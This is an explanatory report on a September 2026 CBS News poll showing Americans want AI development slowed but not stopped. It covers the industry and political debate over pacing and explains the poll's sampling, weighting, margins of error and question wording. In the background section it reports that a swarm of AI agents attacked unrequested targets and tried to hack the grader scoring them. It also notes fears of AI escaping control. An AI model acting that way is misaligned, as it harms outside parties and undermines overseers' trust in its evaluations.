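# The September 2026 CBS News poll on slowing AI development

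## Why CBS News asked about the pace of AI in September 2026

On 18 September 2026, CBS News published a national opinion poll on artificial intelligence. Anthony Salvanto, who directs the network's elections and surveys, wrote the report, *Will AI harm humans?*, with Jennifer De Pinto and Fred Backus. Their main finding was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. They also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that pessimism about the technology outweighs optimism.

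In the public debate of September 2026, "AI development" mainly meant the training of ever stronger models by a few companies known as frontier labs, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Training means running huge amounts of data through a program on many thousands of specialised chips until it gets better at its tasks. Besides answering questions, the newest models worked as agents, which take a goal, plan the steps, write and run software, and carry on for long stretches with little supervision, sometimes alongside many copies of themselves. The models had also begun to help build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

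### The call for a slowdown

The poll came out six days after the head of one of those companies asked the whole industry to slow down. Pressure had been building since the summer. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not yet call for a slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). They turned to the government because the labs compete with one another. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a standard puzzle in game theory. Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but a lab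 that slows alone loses ground to the rest.

In the same month, OpenAI's AI agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. By early September, Pachocki was writing that no lab had solved alignment (getting models to act as people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Sloan (2026) quoted the passage in *Pacing consensus* as a sign that the industry was coming round to this view, but thought international coordination would be hard. A few days later, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned and went public with fears that models would soon escape human control.

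On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set off the quarrel. The essay gave two reasons for Amodei's change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei says a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. This is one executive's forecast, and Amodei gives no probability for it.

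The plan in the essay has three steps, and the conditions get heavier with each:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting access to its offices and systems, much as an employee has, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once, without waiting for anyone, and compared it to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
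- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This needs government support, partly because American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported that Amodei asked Washington for a waiver.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as anyone can verify that the other side complies.

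In the essay, Amodei supports slowing down now, although he thought similar proposals made little sense in 2023, because researchers could now make better use of the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so he compares studying them for alignment to doing human psychology on bacteria. Current models go wrong in ways researchers can learn from. He thinks an extra year or two spent studying them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

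Amodei asked for regulation and for time for public deliberation, but the companies' own safety work was supposed to catch up first. This point is easily lost in short news reports. The usual summary, which the Associated Press gave in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), is that company leaders wanted a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up. Somebody who distrusts the companies might like a slowdown for that purpose and care little for one meant to give the companies time for safety work.

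CBS News also helped bring the call for a slowdown to a national audience. On 13 September, five days before it published the poll, it posted *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the online version of an interview by Jo Ling Kent for the programme "Sunday Morning". In it Amodei, the leading advocate of a slowdown, said "We need to slow down" and called the exponential rate of development a warning sign.

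### Who agreed, and who did not

Within days several of Amodei's rivals had backed the idea, though not all the same version of it. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected their positions for the Associated Press on 16 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators and accepted that safety work would slow progress. He also wanted a federal framework of safety standards but, according to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting. He did want the government's help in dealing with other countries.

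Musk reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right", but that summer he had proposed a different mechanism. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release, and wanted competitors to spend a week or two testing one another's models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. He had already proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers, and expected that industry would have to fund it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to a handful of companies controlling it.

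Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that every lab already has the responsibility, incentive and ability to move only as fast as it can train safely, and faces significant liability if it causes harm. Meta's own chief scientist had signed the July statement, which asked only for the means to slow down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the chips on which most of this training runs, said that market forces were enough and that no new laws were needed. Nvidia has a commercial interest in a fast build-out, and the labs have interests too. Huamani and Chan noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI had said it would hold off that year.

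Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a sharper criticism. He argued that Amodei's second step would let a few powerful labs in one country agree among themselves, under an antitrust waiver, on the standards and on how fast the technology may advance. Someone who fully accepts Amodei's warning about the risks could still object to Anthropic and OpenAI writing the rules.

### Trump's answer

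President Donald Trump replied the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that he also claimed winning would help to deal with the risks.

Trump made the case against slowing AI in fragments, over several days of remarks and social media posts. Combined with what his allies said, it is a better argument than the insults around it suggest. Powerful AI is coming whether or not American companies hurry, because China is building it too. An American slowdown binds American companies, and nobody has a reliable way to make China match it. If China does not, the American lead shrinks or passes to China, and the world gets the same dangerous technology a little later from a rival government, with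 the United States in a weaker position to set terms. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who accepted the need for some safety measures, said that losing the edge would be a national security threat. Trump also made an economic argument, warning against killing "the Golden Goose". Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, noted that the AI build-out had accounted for a large share of growth in Trump's second term.

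The administration also denied that it was leaving the companies unsupervised. In June it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two advanced models for a couple of weeks, over fears that users could bypass their safeguards against hacking. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, pointed out that the administration had to use export control law because the country has no law specific to AI safety. David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser, said that if the labs were frightened by their own models, they could slow down without anyone's permission. He suspected "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies welcome because newcomers cannot afford to meet them.

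There was real evidence for the weakest-looking step in the argument about China, that Beijing would not go along with a slowdown. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible in theory but that the coordination it required between companies and countries was "highly unrealistic". On the day of the CBS poll, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), described the American executives' appeal as a manoeuvre to keep their dominance of the market. Sacks made a similar claim from the American side. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that experts expected no such agreement when the two presidents met later in the month. But Trump would also have had to agree, so that prediction is partly about his own refusal and only partly evidence about China.

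The disagreement is mainly about how much of its lead the United States would lose in a modest slowdown. Amodei argued that it would lose relatively little if progress went from extremely fast to only somewhat fast, and the essay compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. Trump treated any slowing as a benefit to China, but he also said that the United States was leading every other country "by a lot", and a large lead leaves more room to slow down than a narrow one. Neither of them estimated the lead in months, and a reader would need that estimate to decide between them. Sacks's suggestion that labs slow down by themselves does not address the problem that had led their employees to go to the government in July.

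All this happened less than two months before the midterm elections of November 2026. Many voters associated AI with data centers, the warehouses full of computers that train and run the models, which had become a campaign issue. Superville and Tang described Americans of both parties complaining about lost farmland, water supplies and rising electricity bills, and candidates of both parties avoiding association with the projects while Trump continued to support them. A person who told a pollster that month that AI should slow down may have been thinking of rogue agents or of data center construction nearby.

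### Slow, pause and stop

The participants spoke of slowing, pausing or stopping AI development, which are different policies. Slowing means letting development continue at a lower speed. Pausing means halting it for a set time, or until somebody meets a condition such as proof of safety. Stopping means ending it with no stated plan to resume.

Amodei's proposed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement is an example of slowing AI development. Labs would keep training better models, but companies and governments would limit how fast AI builds better AI. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and Altman said that it does not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. A speed limit would require time and money for testing and monitoring. Unlike a halt, it would also require an agreed measure of speed.

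The best-known call for a pause is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published in March 2023. It asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Under such a rule, labs could keep working on weaker systems but would have to wait until the pause ended to train more powerful ones, however carefully they worked.

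A permanent ban on superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people at nearly everything, would be a stop. It would end one line of development and leave the rest of AI alone. Garekar mentions a ban on superintelligent AI among the loose proposals then circulating in Congress. A ban that lapses once scientists can show such a system to be safe is a pause under the definition above, even if its supporters call it a prohibition.

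People in the debate did not keep to these boundaries. Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, starting with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Next came testing models before release, then the speed limit, and last what the essay calls full pacing, "or even 'pause'". Yet Amodei describes full pacing as governments agreeing to substantially limit the overall rate of development, which is still slowing unless the limit is zero. Action by a single company also blurs the distinction. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covered Amodei's sequel to the September essay in late November. A training delay at one lab is a short pause for that lab and at most a slight slowing for the industry. The CBS headline contrasts slowing with stopping and does not mention pausing.

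## How the survey was sampled and weighted, and how exact its figures are

CBS News ran its AI polls of March and May 2026 with YouGov, a company that interviews people online, and very probably ran the September poll the same way. The poll of 13 to 15 May is the best guide to September's methods because CBS News (2026) published a methods note with the May topline, the list of questions with the percentage giving each answer. The May poll sampled 2,064 adults and had a margin of error of ±2.7 points. The network's other national polls in 2026 had samples of 2,023 to 2,500 and margins of ±2.2 to ±2.8 points, and September's figures are probably in or near those ranges.

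Interviewing for these polls took three days in May and four in March, and CBS published its October poll two days after the last interview. On a similar timetable, the September interviews would have taken place in the week after Amodei's essay, when the dispute over a slowdown was getting heavy news coverage. A short interviewing period also favours people who answer survey invitations promptly.

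### From the panel to the sample

YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who have volunteered to take surveys, so people who haven't joined cannot be selected for the poll. It invites readers of its published results to sign up and "get paid to share your thoughts".

The company picks volunteers who together resemble the country. CBS states the aim, a sample representative of adults nationwide, but does not describe the procedure. *National Survey of American Adults* (Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, 2026) gives more detail about a poll that YouGov did for the University of Massachusetts Lowell. YouGov interviewed 1,092 people and kept the 1,000 who best matched the people in a sampling frame, in this case a statistical model of the adult population with the right mix of genders, ages, races and levels of education. CBS does not mention matching, so the selection for its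 poll may have worked somewhat differently.

In a probability panel, the pollster chooses households and asks them to join. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, runs such a panel for its polls with the Associated Press. According to AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), NORC picks households at random from a list that covers about 97% of the US household population, then contacts them by mail, email, telephone and in person. Every household on the list has a known chance of selection. The usual theory of sampling error relies on those known chances, which an opt-in panel does not have.

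### How weighting works

Even a carefully selected sample has too many people from some groups and too few from others. Weighting corrects this by counting some respondents more than others. CBS weighted its May poll by gender, age, race and education to match Census Bureau surveys, and also by 2024 presidential vote.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pollster interviews 1,000 people, 500 with a college degree and 500 without, in a country where 35% of adults have a degree. Each graduate gets a weight of 35/50 = 0.7 and each non-graduate a weight of 65/50 = 1.3. If 60% of the graduates and 80% of the non-graduates want AI slowed, the raw result is 70% and the weighted result is 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 80 = 73%.

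A common method for weighting on five traits is to adjust for each trait in turn and repeat until the sample matches on all of them. The final weights in the May poll ranged from 0.1 to 5.0, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted fifty times as much as the most lightly weighted.

Weighting assumes that, within each group, the people who took the survey think like the people who did not, and no pollster can fully check this. If non-graduates who join survey panels in the invented example are unusually worried about AI, and only 70% of all non-graduates want it slowed, the true national figure is 66.5%. The poll still reports 73%, because weighting adjusts how much non-graduates count in the result but not the answers they gave. Interviewing more people from the same panel would not correct this error.

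Adding the 2024 vote to the weighting is useful because the election result is known exactly and the census doesn't record whom people voted for. It helps most on questions that divide Trump's voters from Harris's, and less where opinion depends on something else, such as how much a person uses AI or whether a data center is being built nearby.

### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample, usually at 95% confidence. The formula is

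margin = 1.96 × √(deff × p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people giving an answer, n is the number of respondents and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The term deff is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design raise the variance of an estimate above that of a simple random sample of the same size. Pollsters usually state the margin for p = 0.5, where it is widest.

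For the May poll, a simple random sample of 2,064 people would have a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25/2,064) = 0.02157, or about ±2.2 points. CBS stated ±2.7 points, which implies a design effect of (2.7/2.157)², or about 1.57. Dividing 2,064 by the design effect gives an effective sample size of about 1,317, so weighting left the poll about as precise as a simple random sample more than a third smaller.

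There is a second way to get the design effect, and CBS used it. It is a standard approximation, 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The mean weight in May was 1 and the standard deviation 0.8, which gives 1.64. The small gap between 1.64 and 1.57 is rounding: a standard deviation of 0.76 would appear as 0.8 and give 1.58. (In the invented example, with weights of only 0.7 and 1.3, the design effect is just 1.09.)

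The same calculation works for the other CBS polls of the year. The March sample and margin come from CBS's article on that poll (CBS News, 2026), and the June and October figures come from those polls' toplines (CBS News, 2026; CBS News, 2026). The last two columns are approximate because CBS rounds its margins to one decimal place.

| CBS News poll, 2026 | Adults | Stated margin | Margin for a simple random sample | Design effect | Effective sample |
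|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 March | 2,500 | ±2.2 | ±2.0 | 1.26 | 1,980 |
| 13–15 May | 2,064 | ±2.7 | ±2.2 | 1.57 | 1,320 |
| 2–4 June | 2,023 | ±2.8 | ±2.2 | 1.65 | 1,230 |
| 21–23 October | 2,355 | ±2.6 | ±2.0 | 1.66 | 1,420 |

Design effects of this size are common. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of error of ±3.48 percentage points for its summer AI survey of 1,320 adults.

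If the September poll was like the others in the series, its effective sample was between 1,200 and 2,000 people. If May's figure is typical, a result of 60% has a margin of error of ±2.6 points, and a result of 10% has one of ±1.6 points. A result of 53% or more would then be a majority by more than the margin of error. The margin is larger for the gap between two answers to the same question, because a respondent who switches from one to the other changes both. If 45% choose one answer and 40% another, the margin on the five-point lead is about five points.

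### Parties and age groups

A crosstab table splits the answers by group, and each group has a larger margin of error than the whole sample because it is much smaller. In May the weighted sample contained 611 Republicans, 602 Democrats and 708 independents. With the same design effect of 1.57, the margin is about ±5 points for either party and ±4.6 for independents. It is ±6 for the 415 respondents under 30 and nearly ±8 for the 254 Black respondents.

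These figures are rough, for two reasons. First, the group sizes in the CBS crosstabs are weighted. If YouGov had trouble finding young people and counted each one more heavily, it interviewed fewer of them than the crosstabs show. Second, the design effect varies from group to group. AP-NORC (2026) published separate margins for its September poll of 2,140 adults: ±4.7 points for 669 Republicans, ±4.3 for 1,066 Democrats and ±6.6 for 405 independents and others. These margins imply design effects of about 1.5, 2.1 and 1.8.

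Comparisons between groups are less exact still, because both figures can be off. The margin for the gap between Republicans and Democrats is √(5² + 5²), or about seven points. In its article on the May poll, CBS News (2026) wrote that most younger and older Americans expected AI to reduce jobs, but younger people "relatively less so". The figures were 57% for those under 30 and 66% for those 65 and over. That nine-point gap has a margin of about eight points, so the data only just support the claim. The 13-point gap between the under-30s and people aged 45 to 64, 70% of whom expected AI to reduce jobs, is more certain.

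### Volunteers, careless answers and AI

All of these margins cover only chance error. CBS warned in its May methods note that the margin leaves out "potential selection bias in panel participation". With an opt-in panel, the formula is valid only if weighting has made the volunteers equivalent to a random sample. People who take paid surveys online are probably more comfortable with technology than people who don't, and may use AI more. That could make them friendlier to AI than the country as a whole, or better informed about what it can do and more alarmed. Pollsters can't correct for these differences using the census or the 2024 vote.

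Some volunteers also answer carelessly or falsely, to finish quickly and collect the payment. The Pew Research Center once asked an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes. In a December 2023 YouGov poll for The Economist, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew rechecked this finding on its own probability panel, the figure was 3%.

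Careless answers distort rare opinions proportionally much more than common ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of respondents click at random among four options. An opinion held by 60% of people would then show up as about 58%, while one held by 2% would show up as about 3%. A majority for slowing AI could remain a majority despite a good deal of random clicking, but a small percentage in a crosstab of young adults deserves suspicion.

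Polls usually guard against inattentive respondents with an attention check, a question with an obvious right answer. *AI Toplines* (2026), a web-panel poll of 1,007 likely voters in June, used attention checks and also weighted respondents by whether they had passed them. The poll is from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group that commissions polls on AI.

Attention checks are a poor defence against AI. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI program that took online surveys as an invented person, with a consistent background and realistic reading times. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks. Such a program also distorts results more than random clicking does. Random clicks spread over all the options, but somebody running many AI respondents could push a result in a chosen direction, and even someone who only wanted the survey payment would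 be adding an AI model's guess at what, say, a 60-year-old Republican thinks. Westwood's experiment showed that this is possible, but it did not measure how many AI respondents get into commercial panels. A probability panel is better protected because a program cannot join without an invitation, although a genuine member could still let an AI fill in the form.

Pollsters who use opt-in panels can reasonably reply that probability panels also depend on weighting. Those panels select households at random, but most invited households never join, and many members skip any given survey, so weighting has to make up for the missing people. The design effect of AP-NORC's September poll was about 1.9, higher than that of CBS's May poll, although some of that may come from the way NORC draws its panel. Long-running opt-in panels also keep records of their members' earlier answers. In its own polling,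 YouGov weights by the party identification its members gave around 8 November 2024, just after the election, so it doesn't have to rely on their memory two years later. Opt-in polls have also often forecast elections about as well as other polls.

The election record shows how well these pollsters measure voting, which they have the most practice measuring and for which the 2024 vote is most useful as a weight. Opt-in samples have done less well on other subjects. In 2023 Pew tested three opt-in and three probability samples against benchmarks, mostly from high-quality government surveys, on questions such as whether people received food stamps. The opt-in samples were off by about six points on average and the probability samples by under three. The opt-in errors were largest for young and Hispanic adults. Panels differ in quality, so YouGov's average error may differ from the one Pew found.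 There is no benchmark for whether people want AI slowed, so nobody can measure the September poll's error directly.

Six points is still a more sensible allowance for error than the published 2.7 for a single national figure from a poll of this kind. With that allowance, a finding of 60% or more would still be a majority, but the true figure behind a finding of 53% could be below half, which the published margin would rule out.

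## The question on pace, its answer options and who chose each

CBS News summarized the result of its pace question in a headline saying that Americans "want to slow development but not stop it". The network's video about the poll attributed that view to "most Americans". Neither gives a percentage, and the wording could fit quite different results. More than half of respondents may have chosen slowing AI, or more than half may have chosen either slowing or stopping it, with only a minority choosing to stop.

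The headline at least treats slowing and stopping as different answers, which pollsters have sometimes merged. In an older poll by AIPI and YouGov, 62% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", according to a list of surveys by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. That figure doesn't show how many wanted a stop.

### One table, two headlines

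Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pollster offers four answers and gets these results:

| Answer | Share | Wants less speed | Wants development to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 15% | 15% | – |
| Slow | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Keep the present pace | 25% | – | 25% |
| Go faster | 10% | – | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 65% | 85% |

A group that campaigns for limits on AI could announce that 65% of Americans want the technology slowed or stopped. An AI company could announce that 85% want development to continue. Both would be correct, because both count the 50% who chose "slow". The two totals add up to 150%, and the excess over 100% is exactly the share who chose "slow". This gives a reader a way to check rival press releases about the same question: add the two figures, subtract 100, and the remainder is the group that both sides are claiming. (If some people gave no answer, subtract the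 share who did answer instead of 100.)

CBS mentioned both halves in its headline, which is fairer than either press release. But the same headline could describe a much more divided country. Suppose 30% said stop, 25% slow, 30% keep the present pace and 15% go faster. A majority (55%) would want AI slower and a majority (70%) wouldn't want it stopped, but only 25% would have chosen "slow".

### When the median respondent wants AI slowed

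Imagine all the respondents standing in a line, from those who want the least AI development to those who want the most. The median respondent is the one in the middle. That person is in the "slow" group when two conditions hold:

- fewer than half of the respondents chose "stop";
- "stop" and "slow" together come to more than half.

Both invented examples meet these conditions, although 50% chose "slow" in one and 25% in the other. A headline about "most Americans" is therefore a safe description of the median, but it gives little indication of how many people share the median respondent's view.

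The most popular answer can differ from the median respondent's. If 8% say stop, 40% slow, 32% keep the present pace and 20% go faster, "slow" comes first, but only 48% want less speed, so the median respondent is content with the present pace. An older Public First poll, also on the AI Impacts list, had a similar result, with 33% for slowing AI, 39% for continuing at about the same pace and 11% for accelerating. Three times as many people wanted to slow down as to speed up, but the median respondent among the 83% who gave one of these answers wanted no change.

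In a January 2024 survey by the polling firm Verasight, the share in favour of slowing was closer to half. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that 47% favoured slowing, 24% favoured speeding up and 29% took neither side. The 47% includes 24% who fully favoured slowing. The title is accurate, but the median respondent took neither side. The margin of error was ±3.5 points, so the true share for slowing could have been just over half.

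CBS's poll used an opt-in sample, so its results need an allowance of about six points for error. The median answer would safely be "slow" if "stop" and "slow" together came to 56% or more and "stop" alone came to 44% or less.

The economist Duncan Black published a theorem in 1948 showing that the median voter's favourite policy beats every alternative in a two-way vote, provided that voters can be lined up along one dimension and each likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite. On those assumptions, the table above implies that slowing would beat stopping by 85 to 15 and the present pace by 65 to 35.

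The condition could fail for AI. Someone might think a worldwide stop would be best but that a slowdown in the United States alone would only help China, and so prefer the present pace to slowing. If everyone who chose "stop" in the divided example thought this way, slowing would lose to the present pace by 25 to 75. In the table, half the respondents chose "slow", so slowing could do no worse than tie. The share who chose "slow" therefore matters even when the median is clear.

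### Age, party and use of AI

The available evidence suggests that most people in every generation want AI developed slowly, at least when they have only two answers to choose from. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported a Harris poll in which 77% of Americans preferred companies to develop AI slowly, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% preferred them to develop it quickly, even if that led to mistakes. The slower option won 91% of baby boomers, 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z. Support doesn't rise steadily with age, since it was higher in Generation Z than among millennials.

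Opinion appears to divide less by party than one might expect, given that a Republican president had attacked the idea of slowing down that week. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described bipartisan concern about the speed of development in AP-NORC's September poll. But a Republican who thinks AI is moving too fast could still oppose a slowdown because of China. The older surveys on the AI Impacts list show a similar gap between attitudes to AI and views on policy. People who were young, male, college-educated or Democrats tended to be more optimistic about AI, but Democrats and Republicans supported regulation to a similar degree.

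Differences in opinion by AI use are harder to interpret because use varies with age. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 48% of voters used AI at least monthly, and those under 30 were three times as likely to do so as those 65 and over. If regular users were less supportive of slowing AI, that could be because they find it useful or because they are younger. A pollster could separate the two by comparing users and non-users of the same age. But in a CBS poll the size of May's, if half the respondents under 30 were regular users, the margin of error on the gap between young users and young non-users would be about 12 points, so only a very large difference would be detectable.

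### Do people choose "slow" because it sounds moderate?

People who have never thought about the pace of AI can still answer a question about it, and "slow" is a safe answer because it expresses some concern without endorsing anything drastic. If many respondents chose it for that reason, the CBS finding would partly reflect which options the poll offered.

People without an opinion are the most obvious source of such answers. In the May poll by CBS News, the three answers to a question about AI and jobs added up to 100%, with no "don't know" among them. If the September question worked the same way, respondents with no view had to pick one of the answers offered. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) offered "not sure" on a related question, and 16% chose it. Suppose 16% of the respondents in the invented table had no opinion and all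 of them chose "slow". Without them, "slow" falls from 50 to 34 respondents in every hundred, and "stop" and "slow" together make up 49 of the remaining 84, or 58%. Even on this harsh assumption, the median respondent wants AI slowed.

If the group consists largely of people with no opinion, more information should also shrink it. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a report on a separate survey of attitudes to AI, gives results for two versions of an AIPI question. In the plain version, 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. In a more detailed version, 72% still preferred to slow it down and 15% to speed it up. The share giving neither answer fell from 20% to 13%, so the extra detail seems to have moved some undecided people toward speeding up, without reducing support for slowing down.

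Pollsters can measure the effect of wording better with a split-ballot experiment than by comparing separate polls. They divide a sample at random and give each part a different version of the question, so any difference in the answers too large to be chance must come from the wording. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many such experiments for their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. In one type, half the sample heard only two opposed answers, for instance that divorce should be easier or more difficult to obtain. The other half also heard a middle answer, that it should stay as it is. Offering the middle answer typically raised the share who gave it by 10 to 20 points. The ratio between the two opposed answers usually changed little, because the middle answer drew people from both sides.

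The result doesn't carry over directly, because the middle answers in this kind of experiment meant no change and "slow" means a change. On a list that runs from "stop" to "go faster", the answer that resembles Schuman and Presser's middle is "keep the present pace". Adding it would take people from both "slow" and "go faster", and if the two lost support in proportion, slowing would keep its lead. The polls already mentioned fit this fairly well. Among people who took a side, 75% were for slowing in Public First's poll and 66% in Verasight's, which both let people choose neither direction, compared with 77% in the Harris poll, which didn't offer that choice. These polls differ in date and wording, so this is much weaker evidence than a split ballot. But people who merely wanted a moderate answer would have no reason to favour slowing over speeding up by two or three to one.

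A different effect, from research on shopping, is a bigger threat to the CBS result. In 1989 the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson showed that a product tends to gain buyers when it becomes the compromise between two others. The best-known demonstration comes from a 1992 paper he wrote with the psychologist Amos Tversky. Participants who chose between a cheap camera and a better, mid-priced one divided evenly. Others could also choose a third camera that was better still and far more expensive. In that group 57% chose the mid-priced camera, and the rest divided about equally between the other two. Adding the expensive camera made the mid-priced one look like the sensible choice, so it went from being as popular as the cheap one to well over twice as popular.

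Offering "stop" could make "slow" look like a reasonable compromise, as the expensive camera did for the mid-priced one, even if few people choose "stop". Some people who would otherwise have chosen the present pace might then choose "slow". Adding "as fast as possible" at the other end could likewise make the present pace look like the compromise. The compromise effect may be smaller in a poll, because Simonson found that it was stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others, and online respondents aren't asked for reasons. But the effect also depends on people being unsure what they want, and many people are unsure about AI policy.

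AP-NORC (2026) surveyed 1,036 adults in July and August and showed half of them the answers in reverse order, which cancels out any advantage an answer gets from coming first or last. Doing the same in the CBS poll would still leave "slow" between "stop" and "keep the present pace", so it would remain a compromise.

CBS could test for a compromise effect by giving half the sample a list without "stop". If "slow" did worse against "keep the present pace" in that half, the effect would be present. With 1,000 people in each half and the design effect of CBS's May poll, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 5.5 points, so a shift of the size that Schuman and Presser usually found would show clearly.

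Without that experiment, the Harris poll is useful because it offered no "stop" option and 77% still preferred the slower course. A majority for slowing does not depend on having a drastic option to reject. It may depend more on whether people can choose the present pace, since support for slowing fell short of half in both of the older polls that offered a neutral option. Opinion has probably moved since then. In February 2026, Pew Research Center offered "at about the right pace" and 63% still said AI was advancing too quickly. It's therefore reasonable to trust the part of the CBS finding that shows people want slower development.

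The "not stop" part is weaker. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. These shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both. People who accept a slowdown may therefore also accept a halt if asked about it separately and with a condition attached. Someone who supports a conditional pause might pick either "slow" or "stop", since neither matches their view exactly. Choosing "slow" over "stop" shows which option people prefer, but not that they would oppose a pause.

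### How much slower, for how long, by whose order and at what cost

"Slow" covers a wide range of speeds. An advance that would take 12 months at the present speed would take a little over 13 months if development ran 10% slower, two years at half speed, and ten years at a tenth of the present speed. A respondent who wants companies to take slightly more care can give the same answer as one who wants almost no progress for a decade.

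The length of a slowdown matters as much as its depth. If speed falls by a fraction r for a time T, progress at the end is r × T behind where it would have been. Half speed for one year costs six months of progress. So does a 10% reduction for five years, or a complete pause of six months. The extra year or two that Amodei wanted for studying current models would take two to four years at half speed. (This assumes that progress would otherwise have been steady. If AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei believes, the sums are more complicated.)

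The "slow" answer also doesn't specify who should do the slowing. Respondents could choose it whether they wanted the labs to slow down by themselves, as Sacks suggested, or under an agreement like Amodei's. In CBS News's March poll, more respondents wanted government policy to restrict the use of AI than to promote it, but restricting use is different from slowing development. Fox News found that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach but disagreed about who should be in charge of it.

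The downside of slowing may be the hardest of these to settle with a single question, because the result depends on which downside the pollster mentions. The Harris poll mentioned delayed breakthroughs. Verasight mentioned better lives and richer economies, and fewer people sided with slowing, although Verasight also let them stay neutral. AIPI (2026) went further in its June poll of likely voters and paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each. This forces people to weigh a real disadvantage, but it gives the pollster a good deal of influence, because the pollster decides which objection is strongest. Trump would presumably have chosen losing the lead to China. A worker whose industry depends on data center construction might have chosen lost jobs, and a patient waiting for a new drug might have chosen slower medical research.

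## How answers change when other polls word the pace question differently

CBS asked people what should happen to AI development. Most other pollsters have asked whether AI is moving too fast, which people can answer without favouring any policy. Some have asked people to weigh speed against a possible drawback, or have asked about a halt until someone proves AI safe. Nearly all of these questions produce a majority on the cautious side, but its size depends heavily on the alternative offered. In one poll, support for a conditional halt was 63% against one alternative and 21% against another.

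### Is AI moving too fast?

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is the best check on the general direction of the CBS result. NORC recruits its panel at random and interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, about two weeks after Amodei's essay. Panel members could answer online or by telephone, so people without internet access could take part. Ortutay and Sanders reported the full result: 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

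NORC's list of households leaves out some homes, such as newly built ones and those of people who only have a P.O. box, according to AP-NORC. This hardly affects the result, because even if the 3% of households off the list all disagreed with the majority, it would only fall from 64% to 62%.

In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast." The margin of error for Republicans was nearly five points, so the true share of Republicans who hold this view could be just under half.

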